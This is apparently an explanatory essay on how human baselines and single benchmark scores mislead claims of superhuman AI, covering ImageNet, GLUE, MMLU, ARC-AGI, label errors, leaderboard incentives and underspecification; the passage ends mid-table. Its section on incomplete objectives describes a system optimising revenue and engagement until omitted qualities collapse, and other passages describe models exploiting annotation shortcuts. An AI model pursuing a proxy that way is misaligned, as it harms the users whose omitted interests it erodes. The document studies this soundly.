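Announcements of a new top score often come with a second claim, that the system now does better than people. The comparison depends on a human baseline, the score of some group of people on the same benchmark, and researchers usually put much less work into the baseline than into the systems. On several language benchmarks, people had fallen a long way down the table by 2023. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found them in 23rd place on GLUE, 8th on its harder successor SuperGLUE, and 30th on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

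### How a human baseline is made

To get a baseline, researchers choose some of the test questions and recruit people to answer them. They also decide how much practice to give, what to pay, how long to allow, and how to turn many answers into one score. Declerck and colleagues collected these details for SQuAD and the parts of SuperGLUE, and hardly any two match:

| Test | People and questions | Preparation and hourly pay | Human score |
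|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 300 of 1,400 questions | No dictionary definitions | 80.0, average of individuals |
| MultiRC (reading questions with several right answers) | Four native speakers, all 166 questions | Pay not reported | 81.8, majority vote |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | Five people each on 500 of 3,000 questions | 20 practice questions; $17 | 93.6, majority vote |
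| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | Five people each on 100 of 3,245 questions | 30 practice questions; $23.75 | 89.0, majority vote |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 4.8 answers per question on average | One minute per question; $10.50 | 86.8, majority vote |

The way of combining answers can change the result a lot. Suppose each of five workers gets a yes-or-no question right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

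P = Σₖ₌₃⁵ C(5,k) · 0.85ᵏ · 0.15⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.97

The same five people therefore score 85% if researchers average their results and 97% if researchers take the majority answer to each question. Voting helps real workers less, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. For the first version of SQuAD, researchers instead checked one worker's answer against the others' answers, so a worker who highlighted "in 1925" lost the point if everyone else had highlighted "1925".

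Small samples are another problem. If people answer a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). On BoolQ, the workers got 89% of 100 questions right, which gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, so their true level could easily be anywhere from 83 to 95%. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%, which is within that range. It may well be better than those workers, but 100 questions are too few to tell.

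Declerck and colleagues also suspect that low pay lowered human scores, for example on ReCoRD, a SuperGLUE task that paid workers $3.60 an hour. That is plausible, but systems also outscored the workers on BoolQ, who earned more than six times as much.

Some recent proposals would at least make these choices visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and what resources they could use. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that when regulators rely on a benchmark, companies should have to disclose whether it is saturated, what credentials the people who designed its hardest questions had, and how much they were paid.

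### The 5.1% on ImageNet

The well-known human baseline for ImageNet came largely from one person. In the ImageNet contest, a model made five guesses per photograph, and its answer counted as an error only if none of them matched the official label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a web page where people could do the same task by picking five of the 1,000 categories from a list, which showed 13 example pictures beside each category name.

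Untrained people did badly at this, often because they didn't know a category existed. Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford laboratory that organised the contest, described the experiment in a 2014 blog post, *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. Others in the laboratory had error rates of 13 to 15%, so he trained himself. After practising on 500 images, he labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the neural network that won that year's contest, got 6.8% wrong on the same images. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong.

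Researchers adopted 5.1% as the human level. If they had adopted the second annotator's 12.0%, the winner of the 2013 contest would already have beaten it with 11.7%. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94% and called it the first published case of a system surpassing humans on this challenge.

The difference is 0.16 percentage points. By the formula above, the standard error of Karpathy's score is 0.57 points, so the claim rested on a gap that chance could easily produce. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) instead names ResNet, a later network by the same researchers, as the first to pass the human figure. ResNet won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%. The textbook is wrong about the dates, but ResNet was the first of the two to beat Karpathy by more than chance would explain.

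Kaiming He and colleagues combined six networks to reach the winning error of 4.94%. Their best single network had an error of 5.71%. Russakovsky and colleagues similarly combined the answers of two human annotators. On the 204 images that both had labelled, the two were both wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%. This comparison favours the people, since somebody would have to know which annotator to believe, but it suggests that two trained people working together could have beaten the systems of the time.

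Kaiming He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors in cases that people find trivial. Their system made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories but missed 49% of the letter openers.

### Similar scores, different mistakes

Karpathy and GoogLeNet had fairly similar error rates, but they mostly failed on different photographs. Between them, they got 148 of the 1,500 images wrong, and both failed on only 30 of those. Karpathy's most common mistake was confusing similar animals, which accounted for 37% of his errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors, but none of Karpathy's, involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem.

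GoogLeNet was probably the better choice for sorting photographs of dogs, and Karpathy was the better choice for finding sunglasses on people's faces, but their average scores don't show these differences.

Five years after the first claims that machines had outperformed humans, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison with more people and better preparation. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several categories, such as a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, but have only one official label. So three of the researchers first spent months deciding which answers were acceptable for each of about 40,000 images. They wrote a 400-page guide and asked a dog show judge with 20 years of experience about difficult breeds.

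Five people then trained on a set of 3,000 images. Afterwards they labelled 2,000 others over four weeks, half of them from ImageNet, with one guess per image and 100 example pictures for each category. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but a few took up to 40 minutes. On the ImageNet half, Shankar and colleagues found:

| | All 1,000 categories (% right) | 590 categories of objects (% right) |
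|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9 | 97.0 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 98.3 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 99.1 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| ResNet-50, a standard model | 84.2 | 82.5 |

Whether the best model had reached the human level depends on which person it is compared with. It scored higher than A and B, lower than C, D and E, and slightly above the average of the five. Most of these gaps are within the margin of error. But people lost most of their points on animals, so on objects every person did better than the model. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of which showed dogs. All 72 models the researchers tested failed on the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects.

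The five people were all authors of the study and had good reason to try hard, so their scores are weak evidence of how an ordinary person would do. Three of them had also reviewed the test images earlier, although they stayed away from them for six months before training, and the two who had not seen the images did just as well. The study does show that the claims of 2015 came too early, since all five people scored 3 to 9 percentage points above the models of that time. By 2020 the best models had caught up with the average trained person on the full test, though not on objects.

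### Ten years of beaten baselines

The same thing then happened on one benchmark after another. In this table, "first passed" means that a system scored above the human figure under whatever conditions its developers or the organisers had chosen:

| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline | First passed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 5.1% error | February 2015 | Variants with unusual images |
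| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 82.3% exact matches | January 2018 | SQuAD 2.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 86.8% exact matches | March 2019 | Broader language tests |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | June 2019 | SuperGLUE |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | January 2021 | MMLU and other exam-style tests |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | December 2023 | MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam |
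| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 77% (online workers), 98% (graduates) | December 2024 for 77%; 2026 for 98% | ARC-AGI-2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 60% (average person) | Early 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100% | Depends on the set-up | |

The expert baseline for MMLU is unusual among these baselines because it is an estimate that no one actually scored. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who made the benchmark, found that online workers without special knowledge answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. They estimated that experts would answer 89.8% correctly, using the scores of people near the top in the real exams behind the questions and guessing where they had no such scores. The estimate is for a group of specialists who each answer the questions in their own field, such as a doctor for medicine and a lawyer for law. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had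 beaten the online workers by the time MMLU came out.

In December 2023, Google claimed that its model Gemini Ultra had passed the expert level with a score of 90.0%. To get this score, Google had the model work through each question 32 times and took the majority answer if enough of the attempts agreed. The model scored 83.7% with the usual method of giving one direct answer per question.

ARC-AGI consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed it to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it has stored. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% in December 2024, using an enormous amount of computing. That was above the average online worker but below science and engineering graduates. Models reached the graduates'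 level in 2026, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents per puzzle.

In the third version, the solver plays small games without instructions and has to find out what the goal is. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best leading model scored 0.5% around the benchmark's release in March. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. The same model is either far below the human level or practically at it, depending on whether that software counts as part of the system. The first score is more useful for comparing models, and the second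 for finding out whether any AI system can do this.

Models have also come close to the maximum score on other benchmarks without being compared with people. Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains research-level problems that few mathematicians could attempt outside their own specialities. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% at the launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, then declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 between those dates.

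Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects, appeared in January 2025. The leading models at the time got fewer than one in ten right, but by November Google was reporting 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. No single person could do well on the whole exam, so a high score would mean that the exam was saturated, not that a model had passed some human level.

### Wrong labels and giveaway clues

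People and systems are both scored against an official answer, which is sometimes wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and asked online workers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers mostly use for scoring. Epoch AI (2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark.

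Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked all 50,000 of these ImageNet images and estimated that about 12% of the labels were wrong, including 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper" until the team traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the snake as a sidewinder. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only five wrong labels among 1,500 images in 2014, but they checked only the images that Karpathy or GoogLeNet had got wrong. Because five guesses were allowed, both could match a wrong label unnoticed.

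Wrong labels seem to lower some scores more than others, which makes comparisons less reliable. When Volkov and colleagues rescored models with the corrected labels, general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 gained 5 to 6 percentage points, while models trained on ImageNet itself gained at most 1.2. The likely reason is that training on ImageNet had taught those models its labellers' habits, including their mistakes, which gave them an advantage on the original labels that a person who knows snakes doesn't have. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the new labels have weaknesses too. Their seven annotators were not wildlife experts and could see suggestions from AI models while they worked.

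Systems can also pick up clues that the makers of a test left by accident, which researchers call annotation artefacts. Suppose online workers are asked to write a sentence that contradicts "A man is playing a guitar". The quickest way is to write "A man is not playing a guitar", and after a few hundred such sentences, "not" becomes a good sign of a contradiction. Declerck and colleagues describe experiments in which a model saw only the second sentence of each pair and still did surprisingly well. It couldn't compare the two sentences, so it must have been using the wording of the second. In other experiments BERT, a language model from Google, reached nearly human accuracy on the original questions but fell to chance or below when researchers wrote questions on which such clues suggested the wrong answer.

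People don't see thousands of questions with their answers beforehand, so they can't learn these clues. They rely on an ordinary understanding of language, which sometimes lowers their scores. In one MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong. At a conference in Copenhagen, Declerck and colleagues gave 25 participants six questions from WiC, and on three of them most people disagreed with the official answer. One official answer, for instance, is that "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces". Six questions are too few to estimate an error rate, particularly if they were chosen because they looked doubtful.

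Nangia and Bowman's study of GLUE is better evidence. They kept only the questions on which all five annotators agreed, which removed most of the ambiguous ones. The human lead over systems grew by more than 3 points on average, and on some tasks the systems scored lower on these clearer questions than on the full test. Those lower scores are hard to explain unless the systems had learned something about the ambiguous questions besides how to understand English.

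Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability in 2023. They add that, without a fair comparison, they could not claim that people were better than the models either.

### What the sceptics got wrong

Much of the progress was real, despite the flaws in human baselines. Label errors, for example, also hide good performance. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the remaining mistakes of top ImageNet models and found that nearly half were not mistakes, so the models were better than their scores. But 40% of the supposed mistakes did look obviously wrong to human reviewers.

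Some weaknesses from 2014 have also gone. Russakovsky and colleagues reported that GoogLeNet had trouble with images that require reading, such as a plain container with "face powder" written on it. In the tests by Volkov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored about 9 percentage points higher on such images than on single-label images in general. GoogLeNet also had trouble with drawings, toys and other imitations, which Russakovsky and colleagues thought might be a harder weakness to fix. They were right, since every model that Volkov and colleagues tested still did worse on such images, though the general-purpose models lost only 1 to 2 points.

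Predictions that a barrier would last have been less accurate than lists of current weaknesses. When the organisers of ARC Prize launched a competition with more than $1 million in prizes in June 2024, they said that progress towards artificial general intelligence had stalled and that the field needed new ideas. Language models had done poorly on their puzzles for years, but six months later o3 scored higher than the average online worker, and Chollet acknowledged that this was a real breakthrough. In 2023 Declerck and colleagues listed mathematics as an area where systems were far behind people, scoring 54% on a set of word problems against 87%. They did not say that the gap would last, though a reader could easily have assumed so. Three years later a model had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

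Artefacts can't explain results like these. ARC Prize keeps its scoring puzzles private, and a model that only looks for words that hint at the answer is unlikely to solve a research-level problem that requires a long calculation. Contamination and other problems could still inflate scores, but anyone who predicted in 2019 that the benchmarks in the table would hold for a decade would have been wrong about nearly all of them. Sceptics have a better argument when they question what a score means once a system has reached it.

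### What replaces a beaten benchmark

As Campolo observed, researchers follow a saturated benchmark with a harder one. The harder benchmarks in the table mostly test the same abilities as their predecessors. SuperGLUE has harder language questions than GLUE, MMLU-Pro has ten answer options where MMLU has four, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder exam. ARC-AGI-3 is a bigger change, because a player has to explore before there is any puzzle to solve, but it still measures what a system can do, not how safely or fairly it does it.

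SQuAD 2.0 is the clearest counterexample. It added questions that the article doesn't answer, which a system has to recognise and decline to answer. Abstention of this kind is part of reliability, and it counts towards the main score, so a system that always gave an answer couldn't win. Systems still passed the human baseline within a year.

SuperGLUE also came with a test of gender bias, which checks whether a system handles a sentence differently when "he" becomes "she". However, the organisers left it and a second diagnostic test out of the average that decides the ranking. When Declerck and colleagues copied the leaderboard, the system in first place scored −0.4 on the second diagnostic, while its four closest rivals scored between 67 and 73. The team had probably not bothered to submit proper answers, and the low score did not affect its ranking.

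ImageNet has many successors that test reliability, including collections of blurred photographs, sketches and objects in odd positions, and researchers do use them. But Volkov and colleagues note that papers on image recognition still most often report plain accuracy on the original 1,000 categories, fourteen years after the ImageNet contest settled on its images.

None of the successors in the table measures interpretability. Declerck and colleagues recommend requiring systems to explain their answers before anyone calls them superhuman. They say the obstacle is that researchers design new benchmarks to be scored by a program, which can compare a million answers with an official list in seconds but can't easily tell whether an explanation is good.

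## Why a single score leaves other qualities out

A quality that nobody scores, such as interpretability, may improve along with the score, stay the same or get worse. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues drew together 107 papers that criticise evaluation in machine learning. They warn that summing up a new method in one number creates an "illusion of simplicity", because the number hides the assumptions behind the benchmark. Looking at what people gain by raising the number helps show what happens to the qualities it leaves out.

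### What users want and what a ranking rewards

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, treat a leaderboard as if it were a customer choosing between models, so that they can compare its preferences with those of real users. Economists call the benefit that a customer gets from a product its utility. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't give exact formulas, because every user is different, but their assumptions amount to these:

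leaderboard utility = g(rank)

user utility = h(accuracy, cost, robustness, fairness)

The rank depends only on test-set accuracy, and g never falls when a model moves up the leaderboard. The function h never falls when accuracy, robustness or fairness rises, or when cost falls. Cost covers the model's size, its electricity use, and the time it takes to train and to answer. A robust model still works when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them.

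Suppose a model gets 88% of the answers right and the model ranked just above it gets 90%. If the lower-ranked model's makers raise its score to 89.9%, users see about a sixth fewer mistakes, but its rank stays the same. Halving the cost of running it wouldn't change its rank either.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that leaderboards give nobody a reason to build a small, cheap model that scores below the best, although many users would be happy with one. In their example, a simple word-counting program gets 78% on a task, an older neural network 81%, and a large model based on BERT 92%, while the small model would get 85%. That would put it second, so the argument needs a more crowded leaderboard, such as the one for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Most models there were large and already above 85%, so a small model at that level would have ranked near the bottom.

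People have built smaller, faster models even though most leaderboards don't reward them. DistilBERT is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and keeps 97% of its language ability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge this, but say the incentive came from the savings, not from the leaderboards. They also acknowledge that some leaderboards are exceptions. The SNLI leaderboard lists each model's size, though it doesn't use it in the ranking, and StereoSet ranks language models by how free they are of social stereotypes.

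### Paying for the part of a job that can be measured

What a leaderboard rewards matters only if it changes how researchers spend their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a much earlier economics paper on this kind of problem, starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

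Their model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. One of their examples is a homeowner who hires a builder. The builder divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and care over details, which she can't. He is willing to work up to a point for a flat fee, but wants extra pay for anything beyond that. Only the total amount of work tires him, so an hour on one task costs him as much as an hour on the other. The homeowner offers

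pay = α · x + β

where x is measured punctuality, α the bonus for it, and β the flat fee. A job that he finishes on time but without any care is worth nothing to her.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is then zero, even though the client values punctuality and can measure it. Without a bonus, the builder doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he does as she asks. Even a small bonus pays him for time spent on punctuality but not for time spent on care, so he spends all his time on punctuality and she gets a worthless job.

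Tasks don't always compete this directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus for someone who does some of both tasks. If the principal can measure one of them exactly and the other not at all, the formula comes down to

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₂₂ is how quickly extra work on the unmeasured task becomes harder, and C₁₂ is how much harder it becomes with more work on the measured task. If B₁ = B₂ = 1, C₂₂ = 2 and C₁₂ = 1, work on each task makes the other harder, and the best bonus is 0.5. If C₁₂ is −1 instead, perhaps because pupils who know the basics are easier to teach to think, the best bonus is 1.5. The principal should then pay more for test results than they are worth in themselves, because the other task benefits too.

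For a team that builds models, the measured task is usually accuracy. Suppose the team has 100 units of effort and puts x of them into accuracy and y into reliability, which gives it √x points of accuracy and √y points of reliability. Because of the square roots, each further unit brings less than the one before. A team that is rewarded for accuracy alone spends everything on it and gets 10 points of accuracy and none of reliability. A team that values both equally looks for the split at which one more unit would add the same to either:

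1/(2√x) = 1/(2√y), so x = y = 50

It gets about 7.1 points each for accuracy and reliability, or 14.1 in total. If the first team moved just 10 of its 100 units to reliability, its accuracy would fall from 10 to 9.5 and its reliability would rise from 0 to 3.2. In this example, a team can gain some reliability by giving up a little accuracy, but a team that cares only about its rank has no reason to give up any.

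Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from ordinary businesses. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of restaurants owned by the same companies typically get no bonus for sales or profit. A bonus might lead these managers to neglect the long-term value of a business that belongs to someone else. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't test it. Nobody in machine learning can use a flat fee as the homeowner can, and a conference can't put researchers on one when employers and customers also reward high scores.

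Two recent papers apply the idea to machine learning. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) describes Kaggle contestants who put too much effort into mechanical work that raises the visible score, which AI tools have made easy, and too little into the creative work that the sponsor wants. Creative work isn't the same as fairness or reliability, but in this model it is the only work that benefits the sponsor, whereas the homeowner valued both of the builder's tasks. The paper estimates contestants' effort by having a language model read their code, so the estimates depend on how well the language model distinguishes the two kinds of work.

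In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) examine the individual questions in a benchmark, which an ordinary average weights equally. In their model, the loss to society depends on how well each question matches what people need, how easily developers can improve on it, and how much the results vary. They applied the model to OLMES, a collection of tests for language models, using a measure of what would benefit workers. Some questions were inferior to others by these criteria, though they could have found different ones with another measure of what people need.

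### When an incomplete objective does damage

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when a machine with an incomplete objective would actively damage the qualities its objective leaves out, rather than just neglect them. They describe the world by a set of qualities, and the user wants more of each. The qualities draw on shared resources, so past a certain point more of one means less of another. Each also has a lowest possible level. The machine's objective includes only some of the qualities, and the machine maximizes that objective while nobody changes it or switches the machine off.

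Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted quality has sunk to its lowest level. If one of them were still above that level, the machine could reduce it a little and use the freed resources for a quality the score includes, so it wouldn't have settled yet. They point out that this outcome isn't necessarily bad, because the lowest level might be quite tolerable.

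The main theorem gives the conditions under which it must be bad. Choose any level of utility u for the user, however low. Whichever qualities the objective mentions, pursuing it to the end will bring the user down to u or below, as long as at least one omitted quality can fall far enough. This guarantee holds if and only if the set

{states that are possible and give the user at least u}

is compact for every u. Compact means, roughly, that the set has no gaps at its edge and doesn't stretch out to infinity. In practice, changing the world far enough in any direction has to make it either impossible or bad. One way to meet this condition is for each quality to matter less and less, relative to what it costs, the more of it there is. The machine then ends up giving away something scarce to get more of what the user already has in abundance.

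Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a feed of online content whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The value of the feed is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective mentions only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8, and the machine always raises the first two equally and takes equally from the others:

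| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The optimisation helps at first, which would make the problem hard to notice early. The loss in this example is limited because the feed's qualities cannot fall below zero, but the theorem also covers qualities that can keep falling.

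Stopping halfway would have been ideal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem alongside other work on limiting how hard a system optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves propose holding the omitted qualities fixed, or regularly changing the objective so that it includes the qualities that currently matter most. They prove that regular changes bring steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react.

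Researchers change their objective when they replace a saturated benchmark, but the replacement has mostly been a harder test of the same abilities. In the feed example, this would be like raising the revenue target. However, the theorem assumes that the omitted qualities compete with the score for the same resources. That is easy to believe when the resource is space in a feed, but less obvious for, say, an image classifier's accuracy and fairness.

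### Fifty copies with the same score

A quality can also suffer when nobody has sacrificed it for a higher score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but differ in other respects.

They illustrate this with the early days of an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days for which people stay infectious. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, β = 0.4 with D = 5 fits the data as well as β = 0.25 with D = 20. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 48% in the second. A forecaster can't tell from the early data which is right, however carefully they fit the model.

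To see whether the same thing happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of the same model on the same data, varying only details such as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They checked that the copies had nearly the same test score. Then they gave them stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out, and checked whether the copies' results differed too much and too systematically to be noise.

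They used ImageNet with 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, a larger network that had already trained on about 300 million other pictures. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
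| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Two copies of ResNet-50 with practically the same ordinary score could easily differ by 3 points on pixelated pictures, and the ordinary score didn't predict which would do better. Choosing the top-scoring copy therefore meant choosing its resistance to pixelation more or less at random. On ObjectNet and on pictures with altered brightness, however, the copies performed about the same.

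D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch, then trained each of the five 20 times on tasks that included judging how similar two sentences are. On that task, the 100 resulting models did about equally well, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.90 with people's judgments. The researchers then tested whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and repeated the test for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models therefore relied on stereotypes far more than others, and the ordinary score did little to show which ones.

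Ranking models by bias doesn't fully solve this, because a model's rank is partly luck if the leaderboard includes only one copy of it. On StereoSet, the scores of five copies of the basic BERT model differed by up to 3.35 points. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those six differed in design, size and training data.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in models that detect eye disease when they tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. They probably underestimated the problem, since they mostly changed only the random seed and not the many other choices that engineers make for convenience.

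These were the models of 2020. BERT had 340 million parameters, while GPT-3, released that year, had 175 billion. Some weaknesses have become smaller since then, such as image models' trouble with drawings and toys. But a better average score doesn't show how much a model's behavior still depends on chance in training. Training a leading model now costs so much that hardly anyone could afford 50 runs, so users get the model from one run and have no others to compare it with.

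### When the other qualities look after themselves

The case against a single score is weakest when the omitted quality improves along with it. BiT beat ResNet-50 by 10 points on ordinary pictures and was twice as accurate on ObjectNet, so a buyer who knew only the ordinary scores would have picked the more robust model. Ordinary scores can be a good guide to differences in robustness between two designs, though they are a poor guide to differences between copies of the same design. Even among copies of BERT, those with higher ordinary scores tended to handle spelling mistakes somewhat better, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.43 on two versions of the test, but the correlation was close to zero for most of the other language stress tests.

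A model can sometimes gain a quality that the score leaves out without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. It relied partly on when staff had ordered blood tests, which can differ from one hospital to the next. In a preliminary experiment, they removed the time stamps and the model did just as well on the ordinary test. Similarly, some of the accurate BERT models made little use of stereotypes. Someone still had to think of checking for these qualities, and doing so neither raises nor lowers a model's rank on ordinary accuracy.

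Someone else may also reward a quality that the score omits. Cheaper versions of BERT appeared because they save users money, and most of the researchers interviewed at Waterloo cared about cost too. Companies can do something similar internally. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that rewarding the first set doesn't draw attention away from the second. A laboratory could similarly have a reliability team whose pay doesn't depend on the company's ranking.

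Rewards from outside the leaderboard don't encourage every quality equally, though. Customers quickly notice when a model is slow or expensive. But if a bank's model treats some loan applicants worse than others, the bank may not notice, and the applicants who lose out didn't choose the model. Of the qualities a leaderboard omits, cost is therefore the most likely to improve without being scored, while fairness to people other than the customer is probably among the least likely.

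### Neglected or harmed

A quality can get too little attention and still improve, but critics of leaderboards often move from saying that it is neglected to saying that it is getting worse. Suppose a field has 100 units of effort and spends half of them on reliability, whose level is the square root of the effort spent on it, or 7.1. Then a popular leaderboard attracts money and people until the field has 400 units, of which only 60 go into reliability. Its share has fallen from 50% to 15%, but its level has risen to 7.7. The field neglects reliability only in the sense that the same total effort could have improved it more.

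Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mostly argue that leaderboards neglect other qualities. They write that leaderboards don't necessarily encourage people to build brittle or biased models, but that such models are a common side effect of rewarding only the score. Underspecification doesn't imply that other qualities decline either. If the score and an omitted quality are unrelated, choosing the model with the highest score gives an average amount of that quality, with a risk of getting much less.

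Leaving a quality out of the score does harm only if raising the score makes that quality worse. D'Amour and colleagues describe a case from earlier research on skin cancer. Doctors had used surgical ink to mark spots they judged to be cancerous, and a model learned to rely heavily on the ink. The ink is excellent evidence on a test set from the same clinics because it reflects the doctor's opinion, but it is useless if the model is supposed to help the doctor form that opinion. A model that looked only at the skin would have scored lower on such a test, so a ranking by score would have favoured the model that was worse at helping doctors diagnose cancer.

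## Fairness and interpretability under an average score

An average can also hide which people a model fails. Suppose 95% of the cases in a test set come from group A and 5% from group B. One model gets 98% of group A's cases and 60% of group B's right, while another gets 96% right in both groups. Their scores are

0.95 · 98 + 0.05 · 60 = 96.1

0.95 · 96 + 0.05 · 96 = 96.0

so the first model ranks higher. In 10,000 cases it makes 390 errors, 200 of them among the 500 cases from group B. The second model makes 400 errors, but only 20 of them are in group B.

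On this test, one more percentage point in group A raises the score as much as 19 more points in group B. A team that cares only about its rank will therefore work on group A unless points in group B are more than 19 times easier to gain. The ranking also depends on each group's share of the test set. If the groups were the same size, the first model would score 79% and the second would still score 96%.

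### Three face classifiers in 2017

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured gaps of this kind in commercial programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female. Existing test sets were poorly suited to this. IJB-A, which the US government had released in 2015 as a geographically diverse benchmark, covered 500 people, of whom only 22 (4.4%) were women with darker skin. If a program gets 80% of 22 faces right, the standard error is 8.5 percentage points, so even a separate score for these women would have been too imprecise to be of much use.

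The researchers instead collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face one of six skin types, and the researchers grouped these into lighter and darker. In the spring of 2017 they ran the programs of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the photographs, with these error rates in per cent:

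| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
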